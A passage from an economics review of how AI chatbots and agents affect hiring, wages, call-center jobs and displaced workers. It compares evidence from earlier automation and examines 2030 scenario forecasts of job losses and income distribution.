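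Each of these studies mainly covers chatbots. AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks in many steps, came later. On OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to hundreds of AI models, agents accounted for 0.3 percent of the text processed in January 2025, a month after the Danish records end, and 76.8 percent by September 2026.

Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, use OpenRouter's data to study what agents have done to hiring. They don't know which companies use agents, so they infer it from the stock market. For each listed company they estimate

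weekly share return = constant + β × growth in agent use + b × market return + remainder

over 26 weeks. A company has a high β if its shares tend to beat the market in weeks when the use of agents grows quickly. The reasoning is that investors know a lot about which businesses agents will change, and that their trades put this knowledge into prices. Borri and colleagues then count job adverts at 1,784 listed companies, 34.8 million adverts in all between January 2022 and July 2026.

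A company with a β one standard deviation higher had 2.11 percent lower growth in job adverts over the next six months and 3.20 percent lower over nine. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between a middle-ranked company and one that ranks above five sixths of the others.

A company's prospects could drive both its share price and its hiring, so Borri and colleagues also ran a test around Anthropic's release of Claude Code 2.0 on September 29, 2025. The release made agents considerably more capable. They fixed each company's β just before it and followed the company's adverts afterwards. Over six months, growth in adverts was 4.73 percent lower per standard deviation of β. When they also account for a company's sensitivity to AI use in general, the figure is 4.15 percent, or about 82 fewer adverts out of 2,006 for the average company.

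The decline is in junior and mid-level hiring. In the same specification, adverts for non-senior jobs fell by 4.54 percent per standard deviation and adverts for senior jobs by a statistically insignificant 0.39 percent. Adverts that asked for experience with AI tools hardly changed.

Three findings support the result. High-β and low-β companies advertised at similar rates in every month from January 2024 until the release, and high-β companies advertised less in every month after it. High-β companies were also somewhat more likely to discuss AI agents in their later financial reports. The use of AI without agents doesn't predict job adverts.

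The main weakness is the estimate of β, which relies on only 26 weekly returns, and share prices move for many reasons. The 26 weeks before the release began on March 31, 2025, two days before the American government announced sweeping tariffs and share prices plunged. Agent use on OpenRouter more than doubled that May and nearly halved in June. A company's β may therefore partly reflect how its shares responded to tariff news that spring, and tariffs could also have affected its hiring later. Consumer durables, which include cars, have the highest average β of any industry. Borri and colleagues compare companies within the same industry and get similar results with periods of 20 to 34 weeks, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

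The pattern of the decline also doesn't look much like the effect of agents. The decline is largest in health care and close to zero in technology and telecoms, where companies use agents most readily. After the release, adverts for production and transport jobs fell by an estimated 2.8 percent per standard deviation, as much as adverts for office jobs, even though agents can't do work such as driving a truck. In the first comparison, which covers more months, office adverts fell about twice as much as production and transport adverts. The gap in adverts narrowed from 7.6 percent in January 2026 to 5.4 percent in June, while agent use on OpenRouter grew thirteenfold.

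Since β ranks companies against one another, the figures don't show how many adverts agents have removed in total. Fewer adverts also don't necessarily mean fewer jobs, because a company whose staff stay longer needs fewer adverts to keep the same number of people.

The Danish result and this one are compatible, because chatbots could have had no effect on hiring until 2024 and agents could have reduced it from late 2025. To test this, researchers would have to link records like Denmark's to data on the use of agents in 2026.

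### Call centers

Customer service is among the occupations most exposed to AI, and conversations with customers are easy to move abroad or automate. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide call center employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Of Revelio Labs' 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show employment lower than a year earlier.

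An industry association in the Philippines, a center of contact center work, instead reports job growth, with 1.68 million full-time workers, 4 percent more than before (Ayeng, 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). The country's whole outsourcing industry, which includes computer services, employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025 (The Straits Times, 2026, *AI was supposed to kill this industry*).

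Both counts can be right. If AI makes an agent in Manila more productive, for instance by suggesting answers, moving a call center there becomes more attractive. Fortune (2026) reports this argument, which Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, supports. The Philippines would then gain jobs while other countries lost a larger number. The sources also differ in quality. The Philippine count comes from an employers' association, and Revelio Labs relies on online profiles, which cover some countries and occupations better than others.

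Even in the Philippines, jobs are growing more slowly while revenue keeps rising (Ammachchi, 2026, *The Philippine Paradox*). According to the commentary in The Straits Times, the main difficulty is in entry-level openings, where American payroll records also show a gap. The worldwide fall is still modest. With the productivity gain from the trial with support agents, call centers would need 13 percent fewer agents if customers had no more problems than before. Either most call centers haven't reached that gain or extra demand has absorbed part of it.

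### What workers fear and what they report

American workers estimate, on average, a 20 percent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, according to Hartley and colleagues. The estimate is 25 percent among those who use AI at work and 18 percent among those who don't. For comparison, workers in 2024 estimated a 13 percent chance of losing their job for any reason within one year.

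Among people who don't use AI at work, 53 percent put the risk below 5 percent, so a worried minority pulls the average up. Some of the high answers may only reflect uncertainty, since people who have no idea often say 50 percent.

Among workers in the same broad occupation and demographic group, those who use AI for ten more hours a week estimate their risk to be 3.2 points higher on average. Nearly half of the less worried users write with AI, compared with a third of the more worried users, who more often use it for programming, mathematics and technical design. Hartley and colleagues think people learn how replaceable they are by watching AI do the core of their job. Another possible explanation is that people in threatened jobs feel pressure to use AI more.

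So far they find no sign that the fears have come true. A rise of ten percentage points in an occupation's predicted AI use was associated with 2.7 percent fewer adverts, which is not statistically significant, and with no significant rise in moves into unemployment. However, their advert data end in February 2025, before AI agents spread. The result also depends on how they measure exposure. When they use Anthropic's measure of actual AI use instead of a rating of what AI could do, adverts fall by a statistically significant 11 percent. They distrust this estimate because firms may turn to AI most where they are already cutting costs.

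In an August 2026 YouGov poll, about 3 percent of people said they had lost a job to AI. People who lose their jobs often don't know the real reason, and an employer may find it easier to blame AI than falling sales. The figure also excludes graduates who were never hired.

Earlier research cited by Hartley and colleagues found that people who expect to be laid off cut their spending in advance. Widespread worry about AI could therefore weaken demand before AI has displaced many workers, even if the fears turn out to be wrong. This would be an early form of the growth problem caused by lost spending.

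### Has AI held down pay?

Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025 in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for Apollo. In the occupations where people use Claude most, they report a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found fewer young people in exposed jobs and no change in base pay, using payroll records.

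When Apollo reports a 6.7 percent decline in pay growth, it probably means that pay is 6.7 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Edlich and Slok put the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, which is about $4,800 each, or 6.7 percent of a $72,000 salary. The wording could also mean that raises slowed from 3 percent a year to 2.8, but that loss would be much smaller.

The two studies cover partly different groups of workers. Apollo finds the largest effects among the lowest-paid quarter of workers (10.7 percent) and service workers (24.3 percent), and no significant effect among top earners. The payroll sample leans toward large firms, so it could have missed a fall in pay in low-paid jobs at small firms.

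That can't be the whole explanation, because a 24 percent loss within a couple of years would be hard to miss in other wage data. The comparison group is a more likely cause. Pay in restaurants, warehouses and other low-wage work that AI hardly touches rose unusually fast after the pandemic, so low-paid desk jobs would seem to fall behind by comparison, with or without AI. Apollo also rates exposure by actual use of Claude, so it has the same problem that led Hartley and colleagues to distrust this kind of measure.

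The loss of junior jobs can't explain why the studies disagree either, because it raises average pay. Suppose an occupation has 80 senior workers earning $100,000 and 20 juniors earning $50,000. The average is $90,000. If four juniors leave and aren't replaced, the average rises to about $91,700, even though nobody got a raise. The same effect could explain Borri and colleagues' finding that advertised pay rose slightly at companies with a high β, where junior adverts had become scarcer.

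Humlum and Vestergaard's study avoids this problem by following the same individuals over time. It finds no effect on pay in any of the 11 occupations, including office clerks and customer support staff, though the margins of error for single occupations are wide. At least up to the end of 2024, this is better evidence than averages for whole occupations, and it is consistent with the payroll records. Edlich and Slok conclude that firms are keeping AI's gains by holding down wages. That would be a distribution problem, though a small one so far, since $28 billion is about 0.1 percent of American GDP. But they infer this from pay and employment, and a firm can also hold down pay because it has no gains to share.

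## Earlier waves of automation: what displaced workers lost and where new jobs came from

Data on AI and jobs cover less than four years, which is too short to show where displaced workers end up. Earlier machines displaced people for two centuries while total employment kept growing, and optimists expect the same from AI. But many of the displaced workers did badly for years, and most of the new jobs went to other people.

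### The case that growth absorbs displaced workers

Optimists often accuse people who fear mass unemployment of the "lump of labor" error, which is to assume that there is a fixed amount of work, so that any work a machine does is lost to people. The British economist David Schloss coined the phrase in 1891. *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* (2026) is a forceful recent version of the charge. It was published by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and has a financial interest in the argument.

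About a third of American workers had farm jobs in the early twentieth century, and about 2 percent did in 2017. Farm output almost tripled, and workers moved into factories, shops, offices and hospitals. Travel agencies now employ about half as many people as in 2000, but their average weekly pay rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average to 99 percent. Allowing for the aging of the population, about the same share of Americans has a job as in 2000.

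These examples show that an economy can lose most of a large occupation without lasting mass unemployment. They are weaker evidence of how the travel agents themselves fared, because the share of people in work could be the same today even if many former agents had retired early or taken worse jobs, as long as other people found work in their place.

The theory behind the lump-of-labor charge also depends on a constant labor share, the share of income that goes to workers, which optimists seldom mention. The theory holds that higher productivity gives people more to spend, and since their wants have no limit, they will always want more output. But Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, point out that demand for labor grows in proportion to productivity only if the labor share stays constant. If the share falls as fast as output grows, people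 still buy more, but machines supply the extra output and labor income stays flat. For much of the twentieth century the labor share was stable enough for economists to ignore this. Since the early 2000s it has fallen by about 6 percentage points in the United States, or a tenth of its earlier level.

### Counting jobs that did not exist in 1940

The best evidence on where new jobs come from is the US Census Bureau's list of job titles, which it uses to classify people's own descriptions of their work. When enough people write in a job that fits no existing title, the Bureau adds one. It added "airplane designer" in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compares successive editions of the list and discards titles that only reword old ones. The Bureau doesn't publish how many people hold each title, so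 the paper assumes that an occupation's workers are spread evenly across its titles. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, 5 percent of its workers count as doing new work. By this method, about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles added since 1940.

Joseph Briggs, who leads the global economics team at Goldman Sachs Research, attributes about 85 percent of job growth over the past 80 years to positions created by technology. The 60 percent estimate implies a similar share. Employment grew from roughly 47 million in 1940 to 156 million in 2018, and 60 percent of the 2018 total is about 94 million jobs, or 86 percent of the growth.

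Both percentages are probably too high. For their 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues used the job descriptions that individuals wrote in a large government survey between 2011 and 2023 to count workers in new titles directly. They found 18.3 percent of workers in titles added since 1970, compared with about a third under the older method. If the older method overstated the share in titles added since 1940 by the same proportion, the 60 percent would fall to about a third. The right correction is probably smaller, because new titles take time to attract workers and those from the 1950s have had longer to do so.

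Some new titles describe old work. "Sommelier" joined the list in 2010 because the job, which already existed, had become common enough. According to the 2026 paper, only about a third of workers in new titles have jobs linked to technology, such as database administrator. Others have jobs such as drama therapist or conference planner, which probably owe more to incomes, tastes and demographics. Many of these jobs still fit the optimists' argument, which relies partly on customers becoming richer. Goldman Sachs counts about 1 million Americans in jobs of this kind that emerged over the last 30 years in pet care, nail salons, tutoring and athletic coaching.

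The evidence on whether displaced workers can get the new jobs is discouraging. Young people, graduates and city dwellers are the most likely to do new work, even within the same detailed occupation. In 1950, more than four in ten workers in new job titles were in production or clerical occupations, which paid mid-level wages. In recent data, more than four in ten are professionals or managers. For people without a college education, much of the new work since 1980 has been in health and personal services, which pay less than the factory and office jobs they replaced.

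New work pays about 1.8 percent more than old work, after controlling for occupation, industry, county and personal characteristics. The premium is 4.7 percent for job titles added between 2000 and 2018, and titles from the 1970s carry no premium. Autor and colleagues think the premium reflects scarce expertise, which loses value as more people acquire it, but they can't rule out that the newest titles were better jobs from the start.

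Automation by itself doesn't seem to produce new work. In the 2024 study, researchers compared the text of every American utility patent since 1920 with descriptions of what each occupation produces and the tasks its workers do. A patent for strengthening fingernails resembles the output of nail technicians, while one for an automatic mail-processing machine resembles the tasks of mail handlers. Occupations whose output resembled new patents gained new titles and jobs, while those whose tasks resembled new patents lost jobs and gained no extra titles. The pattern held when the researchers used only patenting that stemmed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, which they did to check that inventors weren't simply following jobs that were already growing.

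Demand also affects where new jobs come from. MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers* reports that government-backed factories and research during the Second World War accounted for a huge amount of new work. Growth has therefore created new jobs most reliably where somebody invested in new products or activities. There is much less reason to expect new jobs from investment that only makes existing work cheaper.

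### What the displaced workers lost

Economists who follow individual displaced workers find large and lasting earnings losses. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan used administrative records from Pennsylvania to follow long-serving employees who left firms in distress between 1980 and 1986. In the long run these workers earned about 25 percent less a year than if they had kept their jobs. Their earnings began to fall before they left, and the losses were large even for those who found jobs at similar firms.

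In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter used Social Security records to study men who had worked for at least three years at larger employers. Those who lost their jobs in a mass layoff lost future earnings worth 1.4 years of their previous pay if national unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. For someone who had earned $50,000 a year, those losses are about $70,000 and $140,000.

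Neither study separates automation from other causes of mass layoffs. Its effect can be isolated in the case of telephone operators, because AT&T switched to mechanical equipment city by city between 1920 and 1940. After a city switched, operator employment there fell by 50 to 80 percent within a decade. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that switched earlier and later. Young women who might once have become operators found other work, for example as secretaries or in restaurants, and their overall employment didn't fall. Ten years later, the women who had been operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

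Competition from China had similar effects on whole regions. Imports, like machines, take work away from particular people while making goods cheaper for everyone. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared American local labor markets between 1990 and 2007 by how much their industries competed with Chinese goods. Places with more competition had higher unemployment, fewer people in the labor force and lower wages. Chinese imports accounted for about a quarter of the national fall in manufacturing employment. Government benefits rose in these places but replaced only a small part of what households lost. *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics* (Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro, 2019) estimated that trade with China still raised average American welfare by 0.2 percent.

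*Places versus People* (2025), by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and colleagues, returned to these regions and found that employment more than recovered after 2010. The new workers were mainly young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs, often in low-paid services such as retail and hospitality. Few former factory workers moved into the growing industries or left the area, and they did not fully regain their earnings. The total number of jobs is therefore a misleading guide to how displaced workers fared. Farming probably shrank in much the same way over most of a century, as farmers' children chose other work.

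This was a distribution problem, because the gains were large enough to cover the losses but nobody compensated the losers. The average gain was tiny and a minority had very large losses, so the average is a poor guide to how people experience such a change where it happens.

Technological change can also leave workers as a whole behind for a long time. According to Robert Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009), output per worker in Britain rose by 37 percent between 1800 and 1840 while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. Wages caught up in the second half of the century. Allen argues that the new factories needed a great deal of capital and that almost all saving came out of profits, so wages began to rise only after capitalists had accumulated enough. Berg and colleagues' model, in which wages can take generations to recover from automation, works in a similar way.

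Historians disagree about how flat wages were. Gregory Clark's estimates show them rising earlier and faster, largely because he measures the cost of living differently. War and rapid population growth also held wages down in those decades, so machines were not the only cause. Even on a milder reading, the wait for higher pay lasted much of a working life.

### New tasks fell behind after 1987

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* measures whether new tasks have kept up with automated ones. The two economists take the change in each American industry's labor share over five-year periods and remove the part that comes from changes in the prices of labor and capital. They attribute any remaining fall to automation and any remaining rise to new tasks. The table gives their estimates of the effect on demand for labor, excluding the boost from higher productivity.

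| Effect on demand for labor | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | −0.48% a year | −0.70% a year |
| New tasks | +0.47% a year | +0.35% a year |
| Net effect | −0.01% a year | −0.35% a year |
| Net effect over the whole period | about −0.4% | about −10% |

Faster automation accounts for about two thirds of the deterioration after 1987, and fewer new tasks account for the rest. Productivity growth slowed over the same period, so the extra automation didn't bring the extra output that might have made up for it. Acemoglu and Restrepo's account therefore points partly to a growth problem, with a good deal of so-so automation.

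The cumulative loss of 10 percent is about as large as the fall in the labor share since the early 2000s. This doesn't confirm that automation caused the fall, because Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated the loss from labor shares. Anything else that lowers an industry's labor share, such as firms gaining market power or moving work abroad, can be counted as automation. If an industry automates some tasks and adds others within the same five years, their method records only the net change.

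Evidence that doesn't rely on labor shares is mixed. In the patent data, Autor and colleagues find that automation reduced employment in the affected occupations more strongly after 1980 than before, while the gains from technologies that improve an occupation's output did not get stronger. They warn that their measures are too coarse to settle the matter. Their direct count of new job titles doesn't show an obvious slowdown in new work. About 7.2 percent of workers in 1950 had titles from the previous two decades. At that pace, five decades would produce 18 percent, almost exactly the share in recent data, though they caution that new work doesn't build up in a straight line. If the pace has held, the weakness since 1987 may come less from a shortage of new work than from faster automation and from new work appearing in occupations that displaced workers can't easily enter.

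The losses since 1980 were concentrated among groups of workers who did routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and birthplace, and measured how much of each group's work was in such tasks. Groups that lost more tasks had slower wage growth, and these task losses account for 50 to 70 percent of the change in the wage structure between 1980 and 2016. The relationship holds after accounting for weaker unions and market power. Some critics would give more weight to the rising supply of and demand for college graduates, but the two explanations overlap, since automation is one reason demand shifted toward graduates.

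### People displaced from AI-exposed jobs

Goldman Sachs economists studied earlier waves of automation using surveys that followed more than 20,000 Americans through their careers (Fortune, 2026). For each decade since 1980, they identified the occupations in which technology had cut employment most. People displaced from these occupations took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and their real earnings on returning to work had fallen by over 3 percent more. Many had moved into more routine jobs. Over the following ten years, their earnings grew by nearly 10 percentage points less than those of other displaced workers.

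*Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the follow-up that Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei published on October 29. Mei used the government's Displaced Worker Supplement, a survey that asks people every two years what happened after they lost a job involuntarily. The sample contains more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. Those who lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 again took about a month longer than others to find work, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later.

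| Group displaced from AI-exposed jobs | Extra time to return to full-time work, compared with other displaced workers |
|---|---|
| Under 35 | About 3 weeks |
| 35 and over | About 5 weeks |

Younger workers also went through fewer temporary jobs before finding full-time work, and were less likely to need a second job afterwards. Mei calls this encouraging for recent graduates, but it applies only to those who already had a job. A survey of lost jobs leaves out people who have never been hired, and the payroll evidence suggests that reduced hiring is what has hurt young people most.

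The finding about unemployment after a year is the least reliable because the survey took place in January 2026, when few people who lost a job in 2025 had been looking for a full year. Mei's comparison also groups people by the job they lost, not by why they lost it. A laid-off accountant may take longer to find work because office hiring is weak in general, as Kaymak found for exposed occupations, even if AI had nothing to do with the layoff.

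It is too early to tell what AI-displaced workers will earn. Among all long-serving workers who lost full-time jobs between 2023 and 2025 and found full-time work again, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent in the previous survey. The drop is a sign of a worse market for everyone who loses a job, compared with an unusually good one after the pandemic, when employers were raising pay to fill vacancies.

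### Where AI may break the pattern

The early Goldman results are evidence that AI is repeating the pattern, with losses about as large as those in earlier waves. The reasons to expect worse are mostly predictions about what AI will do next, and there is less evidence for them.

People can use the same AI system to translate a contract, write code or answer a customer. Earlier machines usually did one kind of work, so a displaced bookkeeper could look for other office work that computers couldn't do. Neil Thompson of MIT, interviewed by Goldman Sachs, agrees that AI is much broader than a spreadsheet, but notes that a spreadsheet never gets multiplication wrong. Because AI is broad but sometimes wrong, it is better suited to helping people than to replacing them. This argument depends on AI continuing to make mistakes that a person needs to catch.

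AI might also take over the new tasks as they appear, but this is conjecture. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, which tractors gradually replaced on farms. The comparison has failed so far because people, unlike horses, can learn other work. It would hold better if AI learned new tasks as quickly as people do, because new expertise would be scarce for less time and the small premium for doing new work would shrink. Nobody has measured this yet, and in Denmark chatbots had created at least some new tasks for their users. In the same Goldman Sachs discussion, Acemoglu says no economic law requires new jobs to match lost ones, and he expects the balance to depend on whether companies invest in AI that complements workers.

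A college degree may protect workers less from AI than it did from earlier automation. In Goldman's study of earlier waves, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over ten years as other technology-displaced workers. Mei thinks that people with less time in a job also did better because their skills were easier to transfer. Graduates could fall back on other professional jobs while machines were replacing clerks and factory workers, but that may be harder if AI weakens demand in many professions at once. New job titles in recent decades have also been concentrated in professional work, so AI could be reaching the occupations that have created the most new jobs. The evidence so far doesn't show this happening, and Mei says it is too early to compare AI-displaced workers by education.

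The number of displaced workers may matter less than how quickly they lose their jobs. Briggs expects AI to displace about 9 percent of American workers over ten years, or 15 million people, and compares this with the late 1990s and early 2000s. The comparison is less comforting than it sounds, since that period includes the start of the long fall in the labor share and the worst years for regions competing with China. Briggs's reassurance is that American employers create about 30 million jobs every year and destroy about 29 million, so creating 5 percent more would be enough:

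0.05 × 30 million × 10 years = 15 million

This exactly matches the number of people who need jobs. The calculation assumes that the extra jobs last and that displaced workers can do them, but the history of telephone operators and factory towns suggests that newcomers would take many of them.

Briggs's argument also depends on the losses being spread evenly over time. But Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Briggs has also found that firms in the past saved their automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, many people will lose their jobs when few employers are hiring. By Davis and von Wachter's estimates, each could lose about twice as much in earnings as in good times, even if AI displaces no more people in total.

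## Scenario models and forecasts of job losses to 2030

Briggs gives a single forecast of 15 million displaced workers over ten years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the September 2026 paper behind the task model described earlier, gives numbers to 2030 for three scenarios, which Korinek and colleagues call modest, substantial and extreme. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios and think today's data are consistent with all three.

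The paper's publisher, the Anthropic Institute, belongs to Anthropic, which sells AI to businesses. Anthropic benefits if customers and investors believe AI will transform the economy, but it could face taxes or restrictions if voters believe AI will ruin office workers, so its interests could bias the paper in either direction. The best safeguard is that the paper lists every assumption. An online companion, *What will our economic future look like?*, lets readers enter their own numbers and describes outside economists' criticisms that the model doesn't yet address.

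### What goes into the scenarios

All three scenarios start from the mid-2026 estimates described earlier, in which AI affects 14 percent of tasks and is used in 10 percent of the instances of those tasks. The values for 2030 are assumptions.

| Input at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of their instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
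| Cost saving on each instance | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI's work that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Value of an hour's job search outside one's own group of occupations | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |

The task shares span the range of published exposure ratings. They can't exceed 62 percent, because in the model AI affects only the tasks of knowledge workers, who make up 62 percent of workers.

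The last row measures how hard it is to change occupation. Between 2010 and 2019, about 19 percent of unemployed knowledge workers who found a job found it outside knowledge work, while 11 percent of other job-finders moved the opposite way. Korinek and colleagues turn these shares into odds and multiply them, which cancels out any difference in how much the two groups of employers hire:

√((19 ÷ 81) × (11 ÷ 89)) ≈ 0.17

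An hour spent looking for a job in the other group is therefore about as effective as ten minutes spent looking in one's own. The substantial and extreme scenarios assume that switching gets harder. This is reasonable, because managers and professionals already switch less often than sales and office staff, and many displaced people would be competing for the same jobs. But nobody can estimate how much harder switching would get until AI has displaced many more people.

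In the model, firms that need fewer knowledge workers first stop replacing those who quit, then lay off any they still don't need. Each year, pay in knowledge work falls half of the remaining way to the level at which everyone would have a job. Meanwhile, other occupations grow and employers advertise openings in them. Unemployment rises when people leave knowledge work faster than other occupations hire them.

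### Results for 2030

| Start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, against no-AI path | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, against no-AI path | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage of knowledge workers | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage of other workers | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
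| Knowledge jobs, change since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario, AI adds about ten months of ordinary growth by 2030, and the job market hardly changes.

The substantial scenario would feel like a boom, with growth of 5.4 percent, compared with 4.7 percent in 1999, the best year of the dot-com era. Labor's share of income would fall by four percentage points in four years, almost as much as it did in the four decades after 1980. About 25 of every 1,000 workers would be displaced from knowledge work. By 2030, about 18 of them would have found work in other occupations and 7 would still need to do so.

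In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of the tasks people used to do, or nearly half of all knowledge work. Knowledge jobs fall by only about a fifth, because the economy is a third larger and needs more of the work people still do. Even so, overall unemployment would be higher than in any year since the Second World War.

### Who gets the extra output

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI:

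0.452 × 1.324 ≈ 0.60

If output without AI were 100, workers would receive 60 and owners of capital 40. With AI, output would be 132 and workers would still receive 60, so nearly all of the gain would go to owners, who would receive about 72.

The average wage rises by 9.7 percent in the same scenario, but it counts only people who have a job. Without AI, 96.2 percent of the labor force would be in work, compared with 88.1 percent in the extreme scenario, and the lost jobs cancel out the higher pay:

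1.097 × (88.1 ÷ 96.2) ≈ 1.005

Total pay stays flat, but knowledge workers' total pay falls by 31 percent while everyone else's rises by about half. In this scenario, the gains go to workers such as electricians, cooks and cleaners, because AI makes the economy richer without doing any of their work. Economists who model AI usually expect the gains to go to highly paid professionals who direct it.

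This part of the result is the least reliable. Everyone within a group earns the same wage in the model, so a cleaner gains as much as an electrician. A laid-off accountant who becomes an electrician starts on an electrician's full pay, which contradicts the evidence that displaced workers lose income for years. The model also leaves out robots, which would compete with the winning group for work.

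Anthropic concludes that the main challenge in the extreme scenario would be sharing the benefits, not achieving growth. This follows partly from the model's assumptions that AI always saves money on the tasks it does and that the economy always sells everything it can produce, which together make GDP rise in every scenario. The results are therefore weak evidence against the view that displacement is a growth problem. The closest the model comes to a growth problem is the harsher case described earlier, in which workers as a group lose income.

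### Scarce capital and rigid wages

Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with scarcer capital, setting the elasticity of capital supply at 1 instead of 3. GDP is 21.3 percent above the no-AI path, but the average wage is 9.2 percent below it. The return to capital after depreciation rises to 10.3 percent a year, from 6.5 percent without AI. If investors instead supply unlimited capital at an unchanged return, the average wage is 30.1 percent above the no-AI path. Multiplying output by the labor share gives a total labor income that ranges from about 17 percent below the no-AI path to 17 percent above it.

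The outcome may be worse than the main case implies. When an economy grows by 15 percent a year, people expect to be much richer soon, so they have less reason to save and investors would demand a higher return. The model leaves out this effect, and Korinek and colleagues say that including it could raise the return to capital substantially.

They also varied how quickly pay in knowledge work adjusts. This determines whether knowledge workers lose mainly pay or mainly jobs.

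| Extreme scenario, 2030 | Pay adjusts at once | Half the gap closes each year (main case) | A tenth of the gap closes each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of knowledge workers, against no-AI path | −42.2% | −11.5% | +2.8% |
| Wage of other workers, against no-AI path | +70.1% | +33.6% | +21.1% |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.6% | 17.9% | 24.0% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.1% | 11.9% | 15.2% |

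When pay adjusts at once in the model, almost all knowledge workers stay in knowledge jobs, but they earn 42 percent less. This is implausible over several years, because many would leave for work that then paid far more. They seldom do so in the model because they must become unemployed before they can change occupation.

The evidence on wages supports both slow and fast adjustment. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, but the pay of new hires follows productivity closely, and displaced workers often accept jobs that pay 10 to 20 percent less. The main case assumes a speed between the two. So far, American payroll records look more like the right-hand column, with steady base pay and fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI. If that continues, low unemployment would be better evidence than steady wages that AI isn't displacing people.

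### What the scenarios leave out

The model leaves out robots, so it can't represent the displacement of drivers or warehouse staff, which is one reason it stops at 2030. Nolan's (2026) main criticism, in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, is that the model also omits the spending lost when workers lose their jobs. Including it would probably push unemployment in the extreme scenario above 11.9 percent. The model also excludes recessions, financial crises and policy responses.

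The scenarios use the same labor force size with or without AI. In reality, many people who lose a job retire early or stop looking for work, so they no longer count as unemployed. Displacement on the scale of the extreme scenario might result in 8 percent unemployment and several million people who had given up looking.

Outside reviewers disagreed about the scenarios. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understates what is already visible. More than one argued that AI could speed up technological progress more than the model allows.

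Economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject growth rates above 10 percent within the next decade. Nolan reports that they were responding to predictions of a world ten times richer in 15 years, which would require growth of 16.6 percent a year. The extreme scenario reaches that rate in its final year, because its 15.4 percent is a logarithmic rate and equals 16.6 percent in ordinary terms. Moll lists five conditions for such an explosion:

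- AI spreads through the economy much faster than earlier technologies did.
- People keep spending on the things that AI makes cheap.
- There is enough demand to absorb the extra output.
- No major cyber incident destroys trust and investment.
- AI begins to improve itself.

The extreme scenario assumes most of these. This is a good reason not to treat it as likely, but it doesn't rule out the substantial scenario, which assumes much less.

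### What 10,980 Americans expect

In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults for Anthropic. It asked them when AI would be able to do eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a discovery worth a Nobel Prize, as well as a skilled professional. It also asked how widely people would use AI, how much time it saves, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job in a new occupation. Korinek and colleagues then put each person's answers into the model.

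The typical respondent expects AI to be able to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expects people to use it for only 40 percent of what it can do. About half of that use would be automation. The respondent also expects a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a new job, compared with three in normal times. With these assumptions, the model produces an outcome close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path and unemployment at 4.6 percent.

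Respondents didn't forecast GDP or unemployment, and the match is less impressive than it seems. For everything the survey didn't ask about, including new tasks and the supply of capital, the model used the substantial scenario's values, which pulled the results toward that scenario. The answers about AI's abilities also depended on how the question was asked. The typical knowledge worker's answers to the task list imply that AI could do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030, but the same people said that it could do 27 percent of their own work. With the lower figure, AI would affect about 17 percent of all tasks, fewer than in the modest scenario.

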